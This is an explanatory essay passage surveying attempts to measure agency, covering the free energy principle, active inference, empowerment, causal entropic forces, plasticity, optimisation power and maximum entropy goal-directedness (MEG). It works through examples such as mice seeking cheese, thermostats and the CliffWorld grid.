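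In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) proved by counterexample that a central step in the original derivation is wrong as stated. They also showed that two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature are not equivalent. One restricts which variables influence each other directly, while the other restricts which are correlated. Combining the first definition with a further condition from later versions of the theory prevents the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones. A bacterium that met both conditions would have receptors that its internal chemistry couldn't respond to directly. They leave open whether the general idea can be repaired.

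Sakthivadivel (2022), defending the principle in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle, which uses the probabilities of states, is inappropriate for certain simple systems. But Sakthivadivel conjectures that a version using the probabilities of whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. This is a reasonable approach, since a path includes the history that the averages leave out. However, it would not help measure agency. If the new version applies to nearly everything, it will apply to the candle and the pendulum too, and something else will have to distinguish them from the bacterium.

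### Scores built on active inference

Researchers can use the mathematics without relying on the principle. In active inference, they build free-energy minimisation into an agent from the start rather than trying to derive it from physics, and Biehl and colleagues say that their objections don't apply to this approach. Such an agent compares possible courses of action by their "expected free energy", which is lower for actions likely to bring about preferred observations or to resolve uncertainty. A pendulum makes no such comparison. In 2026, researchers tried in two papers to turn active inference into a measure of agency.

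*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system's effective goals are from those of an ideal agent. The ideal agent pursues a weighted mix of curiosity and empowerment, where empowerment is the most information a system's actions can send to its own later observations. Nothing fixes the weights, and changing them would change the system's distance from the ideal. Kapelko does not apply the measure to any actual system and says the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

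Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026, in *Active Inference*), calculated agency scores for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. Cheese was placed at random in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent could go left, go right, or visit a cue that revealed where the cheese was, but it could not leave an arm after entering it. They measured agency as empowerment, calculated from the agent's own beliefs about what its actions would do.

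At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two options with distinguishable results. Its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Once it is in either arm, its actions make no difference, so its empowerment is 0. Wilson and colleagues describe these three states as intermediate, high and low agency, respectively.

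The example shows that gathering information can increase control, but using empowerment as a scale of agency has strange consequences. The three scores belong to one agent at different points in the maze, and its score drops to zero when it reaches the cheese it wanted. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that if they counted only the actions the agent's preferences would lead it to take, a cheese-loving agent would score 0 throughout, because its preferences always settle its choice. They also found that the result depends on how they divided up the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as any cheese or shock. Every action then leads to a different observation, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start and visiting the cue doesn't increase it.

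This calculation does not include heat or work. The agent would score the same 1.585 bits whether it ran on sugar or mains electricity, so empowerment has to be justified by how well it measures control.

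## Agency as control over the future

Several researchers measure agency by how much a system could make happen, regardless of its goals. For example, a firm with money in the bank can do more next year than a firm with none, whatever either is trying to achieve. Unlike the thermodynamic measures, this approach doesn't require anyone to decide which states or which work count as success.

### Empowerment

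In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated action as a kind of communication. Imagine an agent that wants to send a message to its future self, but can only do so by acting now and reading its sensors later. The more reliably its actions change what it will sense, the more it can send. Engineers call the most information a channel can carry its capacity, so empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues used as their score, is the capacity of the channel from actions to later observations:

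E = max I(A; S), taken over all p(a)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent senses after the last one, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) for choosing the actions, so the score depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

Suppose an agent on an endless grid can step in any of four directions or stay put, and can sense its position. One step has five distinguishable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At a dead end in a maze, it can only stay or back out, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Two steps on the open grid allow 25 sequences of actions, but these lead to only 13 different cells, so the two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the results of different actions harder to tell apart.

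Empowerment is a promising start by the standards that temperature set. It is measured in bits and needs no utility function. It also has a natural zero, where nothing the agent does affects what it senses. The empowerments of agents that don't affect each other add up, so it is an extensive quantity. For example, two identical firms in separate markets together have twice as much empowerment as one.

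Empowerment calculated over only a few steps can also reflect how well a location is connected to the wider world. Klyubin and colleagues calculated it over ten steps for every cell of a 10-by-10 maze, and the scores ranged from 4.5 to 6.4 bits. Cells with higher scores tended to have shorter average routes to the rest of the maze.

### What counts as a different result

The score depends heavily on how far ahead we look. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), who favour the measure, point out in their survey *Empowerment* that over one step an agent locked in a tiny room can score as high as one in an open field. A very long horizon can also hide differences between positions. Given 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell, whether a dead end or a junction, scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek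 Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

The score also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the open grid that the agent could push around. Over five steps, the agent's empowerment was 5.93 bits when it was far from the box and up to 7.79 bits when it was close, because it could reach the same cell while leaving the box in different places. But if the agent couldn't sense the box, it scored 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it could push the box just as far.

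A related difficulty is how finely to divide up actions and their results. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv base the division on what the agent perceives. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one action if the agent sees only the page, but as two if it also feels its hands move. This rule is reasonable for a bacterium, whose receptors a biologist can list. It's less clear what a firm perceives, since its managers might look at monthly totals or at every invoice. In the extreme case, an agent that senses a full record of its own past actions can tell all 25 two-step sequences apart, so it scores 4.6 bits everywhere, even at a dead end.

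For quantities that vary continuously, such as the position of a hand, a perfect sensor would make empowerment infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore adds noise to the sensor. When the noise is small, halving it adds about one bit of empowerment for each quantity the agent controls independently, even though the agent can do nothing new.

Defenders can accept all this. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) deliberately treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment, for a given time horizon, resolution and amount of energy needed to act. Effective temperature similarly depended on the stiffness of the trap, so physicists reported how it varied with stiffness. Someone could likewise plot empowerment against the time horizon. But to compare a bacterium with a firm, we would still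 have to decide whether ten seconds for the bacterium corresponds to ten seconds or ten years for the firm. Such choices are part of the wider dispute about whether agency is relative to an observer.

### How much sensing can add

In the grid and the maze, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Real agents adjust as they go, and there is an exact limit on how much this can help them. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), measured control by how far a controller reduces the entropy of the thing it controls. They acknowledged that control involves more than this, but argued that a controller has to be able to limit uncertainty before it can do anything else. They proved that

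ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_open is the most entropy a controller can remove from a system if it acts blindly, and ΔH_closed is the most it can remove if it observes the system first. I(X; C) is the information the controller C gathers about the system's state X. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could by acting blindly. The proof treats the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed whole, whose total entropy stays the same. Any extra order in the system has to come from the correlation the controller created by observing it.

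For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, the switch's position is just as uncertain after it acts. If it can see the switch, it gains 1 bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If it misreads the switch one time in ten, it gains only 0.53 bits of information. The switch then ends up on one time in ten, so the controller also removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

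Separating blind control from informed control is useful because a lot of order arises without any sensing. Rocks that start anywhere on the sides of a valley end up at the bottom. The valley greatly reduces uncertainty about where the rocks are, but it does so without sensing them, so the reduction would count only toward ΔH_open.

We can also use the bound to make predictions, which is one thing we want from a physical quantity. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow. If they grow by at least one bit per step whatever the controller does, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. A controller whose sensor provides less than that will lose control, however clever it is.

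The bound doesn't account for the direction of control. A controller that always turns the switch off removes as much entropy as one that always turns it on, but it fails completely if the goal is to have the switch on. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which uses a related approach to reduce drag in turbulent flow, Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, which specify the goal of control.

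### A force towards open futures

If keeping options open is generally useful, perhaps it could stand in for a goal. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which more futures are possible:

F = T ∇S

S is the entropy of the paths the system might follow over some future period. The gradient, ∇S, points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and the constant T sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains the idea as an argument from ignorance. If we assume an agent is equally likely to follow any of the paths open to it, its next move will probably be one that leads to many of them.

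In the simulations described in Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence*, a particle in a box moved to the centre, and a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and balanced upside down. Other models behaved in ways that resembled tool use and social cooperation. In Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Wissner-Gross said that software built on the idea "self-determines what its own objective is".

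Physicists found problems with the mathematics. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, considered models that move in discrete steps and receive random jolts of the same strength everywhere. All the uncertainty about the path comes from the jolts, so the path's entropy is the same wherever the system starts. The entropy therefore has no gradient, and the force is zero. Kappen argued that in continuous time the entropy depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't specified. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

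Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticised the work in the New Yorker. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, at first objected to their criticism but then concluded that they were mainly targeting the promotion around the paper, especially a video for Wissner-Gross's start-up. He thought the paper itself was interesting and soberly presented.

A more basic difficulty is that the simulated pendulum stood up because the programmers gave it this force, while real pendulums hang down. Salge and colleagues suggest that the force could be a primitive physical forerunner of empowerment if physicists could derive a principle of maximum entropy production from more fundamental laws, but they add that attempts to do so had failed.

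The force also doesn't distinguish having many futures from having control over them. A leaf in a gusty wind might end up almost anywhere, but it has no control over where. Empowerment handles this case better, because it counts only the differences that the agent's own actions make.

### Plasticity, the mirror of empowerment

A machine that acts powerfully but never responds to anything doesn't seem like much of an agent either. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, therefore added a second quantity, plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They define it using directed information:

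I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, this measures how many bits the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. Swapping O and A, with a small adjustment for which of the two comes first, gives empowerment.

The first result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's moves, then Bob's influence on Alice (his empowerment) is the same quantity as Alice's responsiveness to Bob (her plasticity). This follows almost directly from the definitions, which treat both agent and environment as rules that map a history to a next signal.

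The second result is a trade-off. Over the same stretch of time,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where m is the smaller of the most information the observations could carry and the most the actions could carry. With two possible actions and two possible observations, each extra step raises the limit by one bit. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end the lever does nothing and the light flickers at random, so the mouse has the most to learn. At the other end the mouse controls the light completely, and the light can't tell it anything new.

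The theorem assumes that time moves in discrete steps and that the sets of actions and observations are finite. It also applies to one agent in one environment over matching periods, so an agent can still alternate between learning and controlling. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) trained a policy for plasticity alone in a world with two states and two actions. It reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world, their agent headed for a room where its actions had no predictable effect, because it would have the most to react to there.

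Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. One problem is that whenever a system passes this test, its environment does too. The system's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so if a thermostat is an agent, the room is also an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues required an asymmetry between an agent and its surroundings, which this test can't establish.

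The test also penalises reliability. If a thermostat always follows its sensor, the past temperatures tell us everything the heater has done, so the heater's actions add no information about the next temperature. The thermostat's empowerment, in the sense used in the trade-off, is therefore zero. Its score would rise if a fault made it sometimes switch at random. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the general point that maximising this kind of information requires randomness, which rational pursuit of a goal tends to eliminate.

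The original definition of empowerment avoids this problem by considering every way the agent could act. But the score then depends on what the equipment can do, not on how the controller uses it. A thermostat with crossed wires, which heats the room when it is already too hot, has the same empowerment as one that works.

### Power without purpose

Empowerment measures a system's opportunities as well as the system itself, which is a problem because opportunity and purpose don't always go together. A general who is given a second army can bring about more outcomes, so their empowerment rises, but their purposes and their skill in pursuing them stay the same. A prisoner planning an escape has very little empowerment but may be pursuing a goal with great persistence.

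Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case where giving a person more empowerment leaves them unable to achieve their goals. A robot chooses which of two interfaces to give a person, who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options, so the board provides 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person achieve whichever goal they have, with certainty. It provides only log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits, because it allows 13 outcomes (reaching one of four goals at one of three steps, or reaching none). A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the board of switches.

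They also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that useless options like the switches couldn't arise. Even then, ranking the situations by empowerment gave results only moderately similar to ranking them by how attainable the goals were. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Defenders of empowerment reply that it was never meant to measure purpose. Salge and colleagues present it as a proxy for being prepared. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and an animal that can't foresee its needs might likewise do well to keep its options open. They accept that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. This is a good defence of empowerment as a measure of power, but it also implies that a measure of agency needs something more,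 since steering towards a goal usually means giving up the alternatives at some point.

A measure of agency probably also has to take goals into account. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues considered an interface that, 90% of the time, achieves whichever of two goals a person pursues, and neither the rest of the time. They then swapped the results, as if someone had rewired a lift to swap the buttons for the second and third floors. The person now never gets what they want, but an onlooker who watches where the lift goes still learns 0.9 bits about which button the person pressed, the same as before the swap. They proved that a score that stays the same when the goals are swapped cannot guarantee that anyone achieves any goal. Empowerment is such a score, because it counts how many floors a passenger can reach, regardless of which floor they want.

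## Agency as the pursuit of a stated goal

Since empowerment leaves goals out, some researchers begin with a stated goal and measure how far a system's behaviour serves it.

### Bits of optimisation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simple measure of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by how well it meets the goal. Then find what share of the possibilities is at least as good as the outcome the system achieved:

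optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

If the outcome is among the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. Someone picking outcomes at random would need 1,024 tries on average to do as well, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of that average.

The ranking supplies the direction that Touchette and Lloyd's measure of control lacked. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that saves the world in one position and destroys it in the other. Forcing it into the good position removes one bit of entropy from the switch and releases at least as much into the surroundings as waste heat. Total entropy does not fall, but the disorder has moved out of the switch, whose position we care about, and into surroundings whose exact state is unimportant to us.

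The formula alone can give a rock the same score as a bacterium. If we rank outcomes by height, a rock that rolls into the lowest 1/1,024 of a valley scores 10 bits, as does a bacterium that reaches the sweetest 1/1,024 of a dish. Yudkowsky therefore adds the condition that we should talk about goals only if this improves our predictions by more than it complicates our description, and only if no better description leaves goals out. We can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying that it wants to, and we can explain the rock's path by gravity alone.

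Readers of the post raised a different problem, that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate raw bits with intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimisation across many domains. The problem remains for measuring agency, because a rich person may score higher than a more intelligent person with less money.

The score also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the bare count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did not act. This is an improvement, but someone has to supply the default. One commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that working out the right default is basically the entire problem. That seems to me only partly right for simple laboratory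 tasks, where the default may be obvious, but finding the default for a firm is a serious difficulty.

The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a firm is equally likely by default to go bankrupt, hold steady or grow rapidly. Holding steady is the second-best of the three outcomes, so it scores log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. The score is the same whether holding steady is nearly as good as rapid growth or barely better than bankruptcy.

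### Why utilities don't fix it

A utility function contains the missing information about size. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether optimisation could get a universal measure in the way that information did when Claude Shannon defined it in bits. A good score would compare the outcomes a system's action makes likely with the default ones, and six conditions on it look reasonable:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
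2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves average utility where it was by default.
5. A higher average utility always means a higher score.
6. If an action amounts to tossing a coin between two others, its score is the average of theirs.

The second and third conditions are there because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. The sixth makes an action's score an average over the scores of its possible outcomes, just as entropy is an average over the information in each possible message.

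These conditions don't contradict each other, but together they leave almost nothing to discover. By condition 6, each outcome has a score of its own, and an action's score is the average of these. By condition 5, those averages must rank every gamble in the same order as average utility does. Only one kind of function can do that, namely the original utility function with a different unit and zero. Condition 4 then fixes the zero at the default, so the score has to be

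(average utility achieved − average utility by default) / unit

The firm from earlier has utilities of 0 for bankruptcy, 10 for holding steady and 14 for growth. By default it has equal chances of bankruptcy and growth, for an average utility of 7, but it acts to hold steady instead and gains 3. Its score is 3/14, or about 0.21, if the unit is the gap between bankruptcy and growth, and 0.75 if the unit is the gap between holding steady and growth. Doubling all the utilities changes neither score, but we have no basis for choosing between the units. Celsius also relies on two chosen fixed points, but anyone can reproduce them by freezing and boiling water. A bacterium and a firm have no outcomes in common that could serve as fixed points. This argument doesn't rule out a cleverer unit that depends on the default and the utilities, though nobody seems to have found a useful one.

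The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up condition 6. His idea is to credit a system with the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. He measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the gap between two distributions that also appears in variational free energy:

score = min KL(p ‖ p′), over all p′ at least as good as the achieved distribution

Here p is the default. A system that changes the world drastically for a small gain gets credit only for that gain. A similar formula, with a minus sign, covers systems that make things worse. If a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and someone who wants it off gets it off 80% of the time, the score is about 0.32 bits.

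This satisfies the other five conditions, but the score is infinite if the person always gets the switch off. It would also be infinite if the best outcome had started with a chance of 1/1,024, so the measure doesn't distinguish the two cases. Swapping p and p′ in the formula solves this. Certain success then scores 1 bit in the first case and 10 bits in the second, matching Yudkowsky's figures.

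### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) arrived at something close to this swapped version from a different starting point, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper turned this view into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts what it does.

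The main example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The method starts with a causal model, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. In the example of a mouse looking for cheese, the position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. A utility function then represents a proposed goal, here with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

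Next they need to know how a cheese-seeking mouse would behave. If they predicted that it always gets the cheese, a single miss would refute the hypothesis, so they consider every level of success, from never getting the cheese to always getting it. At each level they pick the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For instance, a mouse could succeed 80% of the time by always going to cheese on the left and going to cheese on the right 60% of the time, but the goal doesn't explain this bias towards the left. Going to the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on, is more random, with an entropy of 0.50 nats instead of 0.34.

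For a single decision, the most random behaviour always has the same mathematical form, which physicists know as a Boltzmann distribution:

probability of action d = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′))

U(d) is the average utility the action leads to, and the sum runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly choices favour higher utility. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. For the mouse, the odds of going towards the cheese are exp(β) to exp(−β), or exp(2β) to 1. Odds of 80 to 20 are 4 to 1, so exp(2β) = 4 and β = ln 2, about 0.69.

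The last step compares this prediction with chance. Predictions are scored by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened:

- The best cheese-seeking model scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
- A model that expects random movement scores ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats. (That this equals the other mouse's β is a coincidence.) A mouse that moves at random scores 0. In general,

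MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln 1/n ) ]

where π_β(d | s) is the probability the model gives to the chosen action d when the system observes s, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the system really does.

When decisions come in a row, the value of each action in the model has to depend on what it makes possible later. MacDermott and colleagues calculate these values by working backwards from the last decision. To find the best β, they compare the system's utility with the model's, raising β if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse.

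A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the hypothesis that it is trying to avoid cheese predicts its behavior perfectly. The same would be true of the thermostat with crossed wires. MacDermott and colleagues mention that this is easily fixed by making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. With that change, MEG can distinguish a working thermostat from a miswired one, which empowerment could not do.

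When the goal is unknown, they search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. They also prove a result that makes it easier to choose a time horizon. If a system's actions affect next week only through their effect on tomorrow, its score for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its score for goals about next week. We can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without looking far ahead, but the score doesn't show whether tomorrow's state is the goal itself or only a means to it.

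### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. Three times in ten, wind carries the program one square further up than its chosen move would, so the short route along the edge is risky.

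In one experiment, the program moved at random some of the time. Its MEG for the official goal was 2.4 nats with one random move in ten, 0.20 with five in ten, and 0.003 with seven in ten. The scores for the best-fitting goal, found by search, were higher but fell in the same way, from 26.1 to 2.9 to 0.10.

In the other experiment the program always moved optimally, but they made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four:

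| Length of goal | MEG, official goal | MEG, best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the official goal roughly halved, though it rose slightly at the end. This makes sense if MEG measures evidence, because reaching a goal is weak evidence that the system was aiming for it when many ways of behaving would reach it. The best-fitting score stayed high because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted.

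Less reassuringly, for the one-square goal, the search found a best-fitting goal that scored lower than the official one. The search uses a neural network and can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound. The score also drops from 37.8 with no random moves to 2.4 with one in ten, which is surprisingly large for a program whose other moves still head straight for the goal. The likely reason is that the Boltzmann formula makes serious mistakes less probable than minor ones. A program that slips at random goes over the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour, and the formula can fit that behavior only with a low β. MEG may therefore underrate systems that pursue a goal consistently but make random errors.

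### Is β a temperature?

In physics, the probability that a body at temperature T is in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. The formula for the mouse is the same, with utility in place of negative energy and β in place of 1/kT. Just as a cold body is almost always in its lowest-energy state, a mouse with a high β almost always chooses its best option. If agency can be measured like temperature, β is the obvious candidate for the measure.

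Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give a reason for the resemblance. An antelope that worked out the best escape route before moving would be eaten first, so real decision-makers have to trade the quality of a choice against the cost of making it. Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of narrowing down the options depends only on probabilities, that it adds up over successive steps, and that reaching a less probable state costs more. From these assumptions they prove that the cost must be proportional to −log p. The decision-maker then maximises

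average utility − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p₀ is how it would choose without deliberating and p is how it chooses afterwards. The solution is p proportional to p₀ × exp(βU), which is the Boltzmann form again if p₀ treats all options alike. Physicists call the corresponding quantity free energy.

After subtracting the information cost, the mouse does better by going to the cheese 80% of the time than by always going. Going 80% of the time gives an average utility of 0.6. The information cost is 0.19 nats, the same as the mouse's MEG. At β = 0.69, that is equivalent to 0.28 units of utility, leaving 0.32. Always going would raise the average utility to 1, but the information cost would also rise to 1 unit of utility, leaving nothing.

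β can also stand for an amount of search. Imagine drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest. Someone who draws once gets a random ball, and someone who draws many times nearly always ends up with a high one. Ortega and Braun show that, with a suitable utility function, the number of draws plays the role of β. In their example with ten numbers and a cost of 0.02 per draw, it pays to stop after about 35 draws. On this reading β has a concrete meaning, and a negative β describes someone who searches for the worst option.

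This is a better link to established theory than most measures of agency have. However, β fails as a temperature because it depends on how we scale the utilities. If we score the cheese as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, the mouse behaves exactly as before, but its β falls from 0.69 to 0.35. Ortega and Braun prove more generally that the temperature can change while behaviour stays the same, provided the utilities change to match. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the parameter as an exchange rate between bits and units of utility, so its value is meaningless until we specify the unit of utility.

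Physical temperature avoids this because the energy that leaves a hot body is the same energy that enters a cold one, so both can be measured in the same units. Utility doesn't pass between a bacterium and a firm, so there is no way to match their units. Economists who estimate β from how people play games for money can at least express everyone's payoffs in the same currency, though a dollar may matter more to one player than to another.

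The link to physical heat is also weaker than it looks. Ortega and Braun start from a single gas molecule in a box, where setting its position takes a known amount of work per bit. They then extend the argument to a coin, a door and a train, each of which can also store one bit. Turning a train round takes far more work than moving a molecule, so each device has its own conversion factor, which describes the machinery rather than the temperature of the room. And although two bodies in contact end up at the same temperature, there is no general reason why a careful chooser and a careless one should end up with the same β after interacting.

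### A scale that grows with the task

MEG avoids the problem with units. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β, and the two changes cancel, so the model makes the same predictions and the mouse still scores 0.19. But in earlier methods that hold β at 1, doubling the utilities improves a perfect mouse's predictive score from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG also has a meaningful zero, where the goal predicts no better than chance.

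The highest possible MEG score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of actions at each decision, so it grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that always chooses the cheese scores 6.9 nats over ten separate choices, and a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time reaches the same total after 36. MEG is therefore an extensive quantity, like energy, while β is intensive, since it stays the same however many such choices the mouse makes. MacDermott and colleagues consider this growth natural, because a longer task offers more chances to see evidence of a goal. But more evidence that a mouse likes cheese doesn't mean it pursues cheese harder, just as a thousand tosses can make us surer than ten that a coin is biased without making the coin more biased.

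One obvious response is to divide by the ceiling. The 80% mouse then scores 0.28 and the perfect mouse 1, however many choices they face. This is probably the better number for comparing systems on one task, but it still depends on how we list the actions. If we add standing still in any of 98 slightly different postures, a perfect mouse has 100 actions to choose from, and its MEG rises from 0.69 to 4.6 nats although it does exactly what it did before. The 80% mouse, which otherwise runs the other way, would also score differently. Deciding what counts as acting at random therefore poses a version of Yudkowsky's difficulty about the default.

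### What the score leaves out

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on which variables are considered as possible goals. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of performing those actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be uninformative. If a system is pursuing something nobody thought to include, its score will be misleadingly low. The researchers conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a system may be goal-directed even when that evidence is lacking.

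MEG also describes behaviour only in the setting where it was measured. Two programs that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which responds to a cold room by making it colder. In its usual surroundings, the thermostat might score as well on MEG as a person who keeps the room warm by hand, but the person would notice the swap and adapt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under such interventions but leave this to future work.

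False beliefs cause a related problem. Levine describes a pizza drone whose map labels a motorway as the customer's address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic every time, so it would do badly on MEG for delivering pizza, even though the error is in its map, not its goal. As Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs, which can't be told apart from behaviour without further assumptions.

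MEG can also be difficult to compute, because it requires running alternative behaviours in the system's environment. This is easy for a grid but hard for a firm, and the calculation may be infeasible for large problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses simpler scores, such as how often an agent makes an optimal move.

### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

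In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They support this largely with variations of the mouse example.

If there is no cheese, every way of moving is equally good at getting it, so wandering at random is as good as the best possible search. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG is 0 here, but point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get. They therefore consider all behaviours equally goal-directed towards the cheese, rather than undirected.

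Zero still seems to be the right answer, because MEG measures how much the goal helps us predict the mouse, and in a corridor without cheese it doesn't help at all. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes the corresponding point about a utility function that values all outcomes equally, which is never wrong only because it makes no real predictions. But the example shows that MEG isn't a fixed trait of the mouse. The same hungry animal scores 0 without the cheese and 0.69 once someone puts it back. A prisoner with no way out could likewise score 0 for escaping, however badly they want to.

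Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for anything its actions cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this settles the case, because the mouse's choices still lead to different states on the way. The definition gives a clear answer once we specify the goal. If all that matters is ending up in the black hole, every behaviour succeeds equally, so the most random one is pure chance and MEG is 0. If it also matters how soon the mouse gets there, the score may be higher. The black hole is therefore another example of the dependence on variables that MacDermott and colleagues already concede.

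Two mice pose a more serious problem. Each can smell the cheese and watch the other, and each has reason to consider the other's choice. If one moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram now contains a loop, which MEG's causal models don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

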